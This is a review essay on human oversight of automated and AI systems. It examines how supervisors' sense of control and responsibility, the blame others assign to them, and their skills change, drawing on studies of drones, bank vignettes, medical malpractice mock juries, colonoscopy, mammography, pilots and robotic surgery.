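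The feeling of being in control is worth caring about because it may affect what people do. The same review cites evidence that people attend more closely to events they feel they control and remember them better. Brain responses associated with monitoring the results of an action are weaker when the sense of agency is reduced. The review also links agency to motivation and effort. If these effects carry over to real work, a crew who feel detached from the autopilot may watch it less carefully, and a loss of agency would contribute to complacency. It might also make people feel less morally responsible, whether or not they are less responsible.

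But most studies of automation change a person's feeling of control and their actual role at the same time. For example, the review cites research in which drivers using cruise control braked more slowly in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. They might have been slower because they felt less involved or because of the position of their feet.

Feeling in control matters for its own sake to a disabled person using a robot arm. Someone who wants to eat independently may reasonably prefer a slower arm that feels like their own. Airline passengers have reason to care whether the pilots feel in control only if it affects the flight.

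Researchers could test whether feeling in control helps pilots catch failures by changing the feeling without changing how much control they have. Two groups of pilots would supervise the same autopilot with the same information and the same ability to intervene, but one group's display would also respond to their actions in some irrelevant way. After confirming that this group felt more in control, the researchers would introduce a failure that triggers no alarm. If this group caught the failure more often than the other, there would be a safety reason to protect the sense of agency. If they caught it less often, designers who try to restore the feeling could be making the aircraft more dangerous.

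## Who feels responsible and who is blamed: simulations, vignettes and mock juries

A surgeon who no longer feels in control of a robot may also feel less responsible for what it does to the patient, but the patient's family or a court may still hold the surgeon responsible. Studies of automation often use "responsibility" both for how responsible a supervisor feels and for how responsible other people hold them, though these are separate questions. The worst combination would be for a supervisor to feel little responsibility while working and then get most of the blame.

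Feeling responsible or being blamed does not show how much responsibility the supervisor deserves. People can feel guilty about accidents they could not have prevented, and onlookers can blame the wrong person.

### A supervisor with fewer options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how supervisors' feeling of responsibility changes when a machine narrows their choices. They had 274 online volunteers oversee a simulated delivery drone that flew by itself. Each volunteer watched ten 40-second videos of flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The volunteer then had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

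One group could choose from all six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. A correct action was always available until the final flight, in which every action crashed the drone. Right after that crash, all the volunteers rated how morally responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

Volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. But volunteers with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

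Accuracy in the first nine flights showed a similar pattern. Volunteers with one action made better decisions than everyone else, while those with two did no better than those with six. The system removed the most unsuitable actions first, so the wrong action left among the two was probably the one that people with six were already most likely to choose by mistake.

This creates a dilemma for designers, because organisations usually employ a supervisor both to prevent accidents and to take responsibility for them. In this experiment, the only restriction that improved decisions also weakened the supervisors' feeling of responsibility. The milder restrictions preserved that feeling but had no measurable benefit.

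The experiment's design partly created this dilemma. In the first nine flights, volunteers who were shown a single action just had to click on it. The improvement came entirely from the AI system, and a drone that carried out the action by itself would have done at least as well. A supervisor is useful when the system is wrong and the supervisor can do something about it. In the final flight the system was wrong, but rejecting its suggestion would not have saved the drone, so volunteers who felt less responsible for that crash were arguably right. The experiment had no condition in which a supervisor could reject a bad suggestion and then act independently, for example by landing the drone by hand. Such a condition would be closer to the situation of the pilots and the surgeon.

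It is more worrying that two options were enough to keep people feeling responsible. A manufacturer could add a useless second button, and the people supervising the system might still feel responsible for outcomes they cannot change. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and think oversight based on them should not satisfy the law.

It is unclear whether the volunteers with one action thought somebody else was more responsible. Their ratings of the developer did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. If the volunteers did not shift the responsibility to anyone else, they saw less of it overall.

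### The person at the controls and the person watching

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) compared the two viewpoints directly by having one person do a task while another watched. The participants were 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, played a quality inspector who had to decide from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from an alert that turned red or green. The other student, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see everything, including whether each decision was correct.

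Each pair worked through 100 items with each of two alert systems. The better system caught 87% of defects and gave a false alarm on 13% of good items. The worse one caught 69% and gave a false alarm on 31%, which made it about as good as a student working alone. Afterwards, both students rated how much the actor had contributed to the decisions, from 1 to 7:

| Who gave the rating | Actor's contribution with the worse system | Actor's contribution with the better system |
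|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The actors and observers both recognised that a better machine left the person less to do, but the observers saw a smaller difference. When asked at the end which system the actor had relied on more, the actors said they had relied much more on the better one, while the observers thought the difference was slight.

Douer and Meyer conclude that observers take too little account of the machine, and that managers might therefore blame operators who were right to trust it. The evidence that observers make this error is mixed. If the ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%, the actors put their contribution with the better system at 25% and the observers put it at 35%. The observers' rating was closer to the 49% that Douer and Meyer calculated from the actors' choices, which was high because the actors overruled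 the good alert more than they should have. The actors' rating was closer to the 12% they would have contributed if they had used the alert as well as possible.

The students also rated contribution rather than blame. Nobody was hurt, and an observer can think an inspector contributed a lot to a decision without thinking the inspector did anything wrong.

Evidence from a real workplace is consistent with Douer and Meyer's conclusion. In *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied their calculation to a factory control room and found that managers held the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the calculation justified. The study covered one simple automated system and one type of failure, and such control rooms employ too few people for a proper survey.

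People who have done a job may judge others who do it more fairly. In an earlier experiment by Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, the participants all did the task themselves, then rated how responsible another person would be in the same situation. They rated the other person much as they rated themselves. A pilot may therefore judge another pilot differently than a passenger would, although nobody in these experiments was a pilot.

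### Working with an AI instead of a colleague

Vignettes are short written cases that participants read and judge. Researchers can change one detail, such as whether an employee's partner is a person or a machine, and keep everything else the same. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette studies with 1,801 online participants. In every case, a bank employee processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not find out which member had caused it.

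Participants divided the responsibility between the two team members on a slider from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). In some cases they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged somebody else.

| Study | Participants | Employee | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
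| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Somebody else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | | Somebody else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4, own view | 601 in both versions | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4, onlooker's view | | Somebody else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

(For serious harm in the second study, the paper gives the first score as 65.6 in one place and 64.6 in another. The lower figure fits the rest of its analysis.)

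In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was human. Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to be to make its own choices. Participants saw the employee as much more autonomous than an AI partner, but only slightly more autonomous than a human one. Statistically, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference in responsibility in the second study. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain the effect.

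The explanation is plausible, but the statistics only weakly support it. Participants rated autonomy just after dividing responsibility, using the same kind of slider between the same two parties. Someone who had moved the first slider towards the employee may have moved the second the same way to be consistent.

The slider may have produced part of the effect. It did not let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the company that made the software, so anyone who believed that a machine cannot be responsible had to assign all of it to the employee. The spread of the answers fits this explanation. In the second study, most people chose a point near the middle when both team members were human, but the answers varied about twice as much in the serious case when one member was an AI. The averages may therefore combine the answers of some people who blamed the employee for everything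 and others who divided the responsibility or blamed the AI.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acting as mock jurors divided the fault for a harm among the victim, the user of an AI system, the organisation that deployed it and the system itself. About a third gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told the participants that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The system's share often went to the user and the victim, even though participants could also have assigned it to the organisation.

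Two other studies suggest limits to the effect that Nyilasy and colleagues found. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people decide jointly with either another person or a machine how to divide money. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people cases from driving, medicine and the military in which either the human or the machine had broken a norm. Participants blamed whichever one had broken it, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The human may therefore attract extra responsibility mainly when nobody knows who made the mistake. This is common after an accident with a complex system, but an investigation can sometimes establish who made it.

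### Less responsibility felt, more assigned

The results of the drone and bank experiments seem to contradict each other. Drone supervisors felt less responsible when an AI system left them only one option, but people assigned more responsibility to a bank employee whose partner was an AI system.

A difference in viewpoint does not seem to explain the contrast with the drone supervisors, even though they judged themselves and people tend to be easier on themselves than on others. In the last study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants did put 8 to 10 points more responsibility on another employee than on themselves, but the AI partner added about as much responsibility from either viewpoint. Participants who imagined being the employee took on more responsibility when working with an AI, while a simple difference in viewpoint would predict less.

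What the researchers varied seems to matter more. Every drone supervisor worked with an AI system, and the groups differed only in how much choice it left them. The bank studies varied the employee's partner and did not describe the AI as restricting the employee. Both results fit the idea that responsibility goes to whoever seems to have had a choice. The supervisor with one button had almost no choice, whereas the bank employee seemed to have more than the AI did. If the bank's software had allowed the employee only to click "approve", the extra responsibility might have shrunk or disappeared, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not test this.

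The roles also differed. The bank employee shared the work from the start, while the drone supervisor stepped in when a crisis arose. The drone supervisors also made real decisions and saw the results, whereas the bank participants only imagined doing so. People may be more willing to accept responsibility for an imagined mistake than for a real one.

This account is reassuring only if onlookers can tell how much choice the supervisor had. A supervisor knows that five of the six buttons were grey, but a newspaper reader may know only that a trained person was watching and the drone crashed. Douer and Meyer's observers saw every decision and still perceived less difference between the two machines than the actors did. Research on cars, such as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, suggests that onlookers make too little allowance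 for a lack of control. If the same is true of pilots and surgeons, restricting their choices could make them feel less responsible without reducing the blame they receive, and turn them into moral crumple zones.

The drone experiment could test this by having a second group watch a recording of each session and judge the supervisor. Half of the group would see which buttons were available, and half would see only the flight and the crash. If those who couldn't see the buttons blamed supervisors with one button as much as supervisors with six, not knowing the supervisor's options would be a cause of unfair blame, and investigators could reduce it by publishing which options the supervisor had.

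### Pilots and robot operators

There is less research on blame in aviation and robotics than on blame of doctors. In *Who Is to Blame?*, Gómez Sánchez, Gordo and colleagues studied how adults assign responsibility to humans and AI systems for an airliner crash. They distinguished two factors that might guide these judgements. Criticality is how important an agent's actions seem beforehand for a good outcome, and pivotality is how much those actions contributed to what actually happened. A captain supervising an autopilot would usually have high criticality, because everyone relies on the captain as the last safeguard. But if the autopilot fails too late for anyone to recover, the captain's actions make little difference. Someone who judges by criticality would then blame the captain more than someone who judges by pivotality.

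*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which a military drone could either strike a terrorist and endanger a child, or spare the child and risk an attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for calling off the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. This result is more relevant to the standards people apply to humans and machines than to supervision, because the study compared a human making the decision with a machine making it.

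A more relevant result comes from *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, in which participants judged the people connected with an AI system or robot that had done something wrong. Participants held the supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the machine was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. The pattern was the opposite for the other people connected with the machine. When the wrongdoer was human, participants also held the supervisor more responsible if the person had worked under supervision.

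People therefore seem to blame the supervisor because of the role, whoever or whatever does the work. This is reasonable if the supervisor could have intervened. But a hospital that puts a surgeon beside a suturing robot may shift blame from itself and the manufacturer to the surgeon, even if the surgeon can do very little.

### Doctors before mock juries

The most detailed evidence on blame comes from medicine, because legal scholars wanted to know whether fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from using AI. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by customary practice, so following an AI's unusual advice might expose a doctor to a legal risk that ignoring it would not.

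*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction in March 2020 on about 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about a drug dose. The system advised either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

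Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, and have no lay jury to decide such cases. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability:

| Who judged | Standard dose advised: doctor followed | Standard dose advised: doctor refused | Unusual dose advised: doctor followed | Unusual dose advised: doctor refused |
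|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Doctors were judged least favourably when they rejected advice to give the standard dose, and so departed from both the machine's advice and ordinary practice. When the advice was to give an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not clearly protect them. The legal scholars' prediction therefore looks wrong for this case.

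Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication. The order of the four ratings was the same, but the penalty for refusing standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Public attitudes may have changed as people became more familiar with AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Either way, relying on the size of the effect in a future trial would be unwise.

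Radiologists face a somewhat different risk, because they can miss something that a program has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues of more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of the study's two cases, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sued. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with nearly 75% when an AI program had found the bleeding.

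When the program had also missed the bleeding, 50% sided with the patient, slightly fewer than without AI. The program's disagreement therefore hurt the radiologist's defence considerably more than its agreement helped.

Some of that damage may be fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning from the program has missed an extra chance to help the patient. But participants may also have assumed that anything a program can see must be obvious to a competent human, and that the program is nearly always right. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic. Giving participants the program's error rates made them more lenient. When both the radiologist and the program had missed the bleeding, only a third of participants who knew how often the program's all-clears were wrong sided with the patient.

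The radiologist's way of working also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the same group gave 282 people a case in which the program correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist disagreed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the program's result already visible, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. The figure was 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the program's result and then again with it. The radiologist made the same mistake both times, so participants must have given credit for the extra care.

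Forming an opinion before seeing the advice also reduced people's reliance on wrong advice in the earlier experiments, so a hospital could have two reasons to require it. But the second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the program misses the abnormality.

These studies imply that doctors who want to avoid lawsuits should usually agree with the program, which is a troubling incentive if radiologists are meant to exercise independent judgement. A radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm saves a healthy patient from further tests, but that patient has no reason to sue and so never appears in a mock trial. Disagreeing exposes the radiologist to legal risk, and being right brings no legal benefit. Over time this could push radiologists to recall every patient the program marks,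 leaving them with only nominal control over the decision.

### What a mock trial leaves out

Mock jurors differ from real ones in ways that could change the verdict. They read a short summary alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue the case together. One expert could explain that the program gives many false alarms, and this kind of information made Bernstein's participants more lenient. The opposing expert could show the jury the scan with the bleeding circled, which might have the opposite effect. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, although Tobia and colleagues reasonably argue that lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

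The vignettes also begin with an injured patient, so they can indicate how likely a doctor is to lose once harm has happened, but not how often harm happens, which also affects the doctor's total legal risk. If following a good program prevents many injuries, it may lower the risk of being sued far more than it changes the outcome of any one trial. Following a bad program could raise the risk even though jurors are lenient towards each doctor who did so.

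The German physicians are the closest of these groups to real decision-makers, since courts draw their experts from the profession. They were more lenient than the public in every version of the case. But they came from academic hospitals, and few may have examined a colleague's mistake in detail, as an expert witness does. They also answered a single question about reasonableness, which is only one part of a court's decision.

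### What physicians say about answering for AI

Interviews reach working professionals directly but record their expectations rather than what happens to them. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about AI that explains its advice. All ten worried that doctors would rely on such a system without thinking critically, which could itself amount to negligence. One said of prescribing a drug, "it's still 100% on me".

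Another worried about having to document whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, because the record could affect their liability. The mock-jury results suggest that this worry is well founded. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals already keep the AI's findings permanently on the image, where a patient's lawyer could find them. Such records help trace a decision back to the people who made it, which is part of meaningful human control. But a record that includes the AI's finding without the radiologist's reasons for dismissing it will make a reasoned disagreement look careless.

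In *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at a Belgian university hospital that was about to introduce decision-support software. The physicians discussed hypothetical systems, and most had little experience with real ones. Many were happy to delegate tasks to a machine but wanted the physician to keep the "final responsibility", meaning that the physician should supervise the system and make every important decision.

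The physicians gave three kinds of reasons for wanting final responsibility. Some wanted to stay in control, and one said, "I always want to do what I want." Others thought a physician needs to know what is going on, and would follow the system if it gave them enough information. Others appealed to their autonomy as professionals. These are mostly reasons for having authority, and they have little bearing on who should answer to an injured patient. A physician who asks for final responsibility in this sense may not be offering to take the blame for a faulty program.

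One physician, however, thought that blocking certain actions could be a good thing with "cowboys, people who think they know it best". The AI system restricted the drone supervisors in a similar way, and medical software could have the same drawback if it left a doctor with only one option.

Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that software companies and hospitals now influence a diagnosis along with the physician, but that formal professional accountability still rests on the physician alone. The paper contains no new data, but it describes the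 position that the physician who spoke of "100%" expected to be in.

Physicians' fears about how courts would treat them could change how they work, even if those fears are mistaken. Two of the ten physicians in the 2025 interviews said they consulted other specialists before prescribing, partly to protect themselves. A radiologist with the same worry might order another scan whenever the program marks a spot, which would burden the patient.

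## Skills and outcomes in working clinics, cockpits and operating rooms

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after working with automation. Bainbridge expected it in people who supervise machines. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect it, so researchers have to follow users of automation for months or years.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can analyse the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. Hospitals often judge endoscopists, the doctors who do these examinations, by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

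In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched the program on or off according to the date, so the endoscopists still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared examinations from those days with examinations from the three months before the program was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the program.

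| Period | Program | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, but they found them in 145. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost the same in both periods, at about 0.06 per examination.

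The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its screening colonoscopy programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal of the study, Zhou (2025) considers this gap important because the time spent can strongly affect detection. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, possibly in part because those initial rates were high by chance.

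Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists found fewer adenomas with the program's help than they had earlier without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect it if the patients had changed and detection had dropped for everyone.

In most randomised trials, endoscopists find more adenomas with AI than without it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rates were 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on the others, the unaided groups may have done worse than doctors who had never used AI. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had been using AI.

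Even if the program did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months seems too short a time for someone with 28 years of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the program's box to appear and stopped searching so carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when the assistance is missing, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. This would be closer to complacency, carried over to days without AI, and would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

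### After the program is taken away

A Norwegian trial tested whether doctors perform worse unaided once they have stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

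| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists did significantly better while they had the program. Afterwards, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, and the apparent gain of 4.4 points almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist had done each examination. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using AI neither improved nor worsened anyone's unaided work.

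They attribute the contrast with the Polish result to timing. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work during a period when the same doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore wear off. This fits the idea that the Polish endoscopists had changed their habits without forgetting anything. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the program, since it didn't help them, and so had nothing to unlearn. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the two research teams overlapped.

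The Norwegian trial is larger, but it can't rule out a fall like the Polish one. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, the final rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 31% within that interval. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group also took around two years to go through the three phases, so improvement with practice may have hidden a loss.

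The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), unaided detection did not decline there after AI arrived, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The research team included developers of the AI program. The editorial contrasts these results with a fall in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but the Polish study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

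These studies suggest that established endoscopists are unlikely to lose skill permanently over a few months or years, but they may still perform worse on days without AI. This temporary drop may be the more relevant risk for a hospital, because if the AI program breaks down, it will do so while doctors are used to having it.

### Doctors who learn with AI

Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies to trainees who learn colonoscopy with AI, because they might never acquire the skill to do it without AI.

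The only direct comparison so far suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors who had each done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training, three with AI and three without. It compared each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%), and appeared to spend about a minute longer looking, though this time was missing for 38% of patients.

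The study compares only three doctors with three others, and they were not randomly assigned to their training. One unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference, however many patients each of them examined. Constant alerts could still plausibly teach a beginner to look slowly and notice subtle growths.

Other studies of trainees mostly test them with the program still on. In Austria, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) found that trainees with AI detected adenomas in 42.9% of patients, about the same rate as experts with AI and twice that of earlier trainees without it (*The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*). This result does not show how well the trainees would do without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), a review of five randomised trials,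 identifies unaided performance after training as the priority question for future research.

### What breast screening gains

Two large studies of breast screening measured how well radiologists and AI programs perform together. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women in a working screening programme to two groups, which should therefore differ only by chance. The radiologists were doing their ordinary job. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI program marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images.

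Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after radiologists have found nothing, and reported 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

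The German study PRAIM was bigger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI program. After adjustment for who read the images and how suspicious the program found them, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The radiologists recalled about the same share of women for further tests with AI as without it. Researchers from the company that makes the program took part in the study.

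PRAIM is particularly useful because it recorded how the radiologists responded to the program. The program labelled more than half of all examinations "normal". For the most suspicious examinations, it had a "safety net" that issued an alert only after the radiologist had judged the images clear. The radiologist therefore had to form an opinion before seeing the alert, as in the most promising remedy for automation bias.

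The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the rest, so they weren't simply accepting every alert automatically. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group.

The "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this label and 30 seconds on those without a label. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the program considered normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where the program also analysed the images but radiologists did not see the results, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group.

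Omission errors would produce this pattern in a working clinic, but the evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Even if all 16 missing cancers were real and due to the label, the safety net found far more cancers than that. A screening programme could accept this trade-off and still try to reduce the number of missed cancers, for instance by hiding the label on a random sample of images.

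Neither study measured whether the radiologists had become worse at reading alone. It is possible that the team improved while its human members deteriorated.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airlines have had automation for much longer than hospitals have had AI, but the evidence on pilots' skills comes mainly from simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took the automation away in stages. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but could still follow the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Without the flight director, they had to work out which way to steer from the instruments. In the hardest condition, they also lost the remaining aids and had to keep track of the flight in their heads.

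The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as knowing where they were without a map display or deciding what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". Research from the 1970s had also found that pilots who took a break from flying kept well-learned movements, but their memory for procedures and their spatial awareness deteriorated within months.

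If this is right, a pilot could pass a test of smooth flying and still be badly prepared for a failure. Requiring more manual landings might not help much if the computer still does the navigation. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at the mental tasks. They suggest that pilots may keep these skills by staying engaged while they supervise the automation. Another possible explanation is that less able pilots find it harder to stay engaged.

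The study tested each pilot at one point in their career and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. It therefore shows which skills were weak, but not how much they had declined.

Hand-flying skill may fade more than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely. The two findings are compatible because Casner's team counted deviations large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become less precise without making one.

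A working group on flight-deck automation analysed safety and operational data and gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 29 findings and 18 recommendations (FAA, 2013). According to a summary of the final report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, the loss of pilots' knowledge and skills was one of its main concerns. But three years later the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, which is needed to work out how much practice is enough.

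### Surgeons in training

Surgical robots have reduced trainees' opportunities to practise, although the robots do very little by themselves. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years observing how trainees learned open and robotic surgery at American hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees start by holding back tissue and gradually take over more of the operation. With a robot, one surgeon can control all the instruments from a console. Trainees spent much of their time watching, because the surgeon did not need their help and letting them operate made the procedure slower and riskier.

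Only a minority of the trainees became competent, and they did so partly by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training, spent long hours with simulators and recordings of operations, and sought out chances to operate with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

This problem differs from the one in colonoscopy because the robot let the senior surgeon keep work that used to go to the trainee, rather than taking work away from surgeons in general. A hospital could therefore address it without changing the robot, by reserving part of each operation for the trainee and accepting that the operation will take longer.

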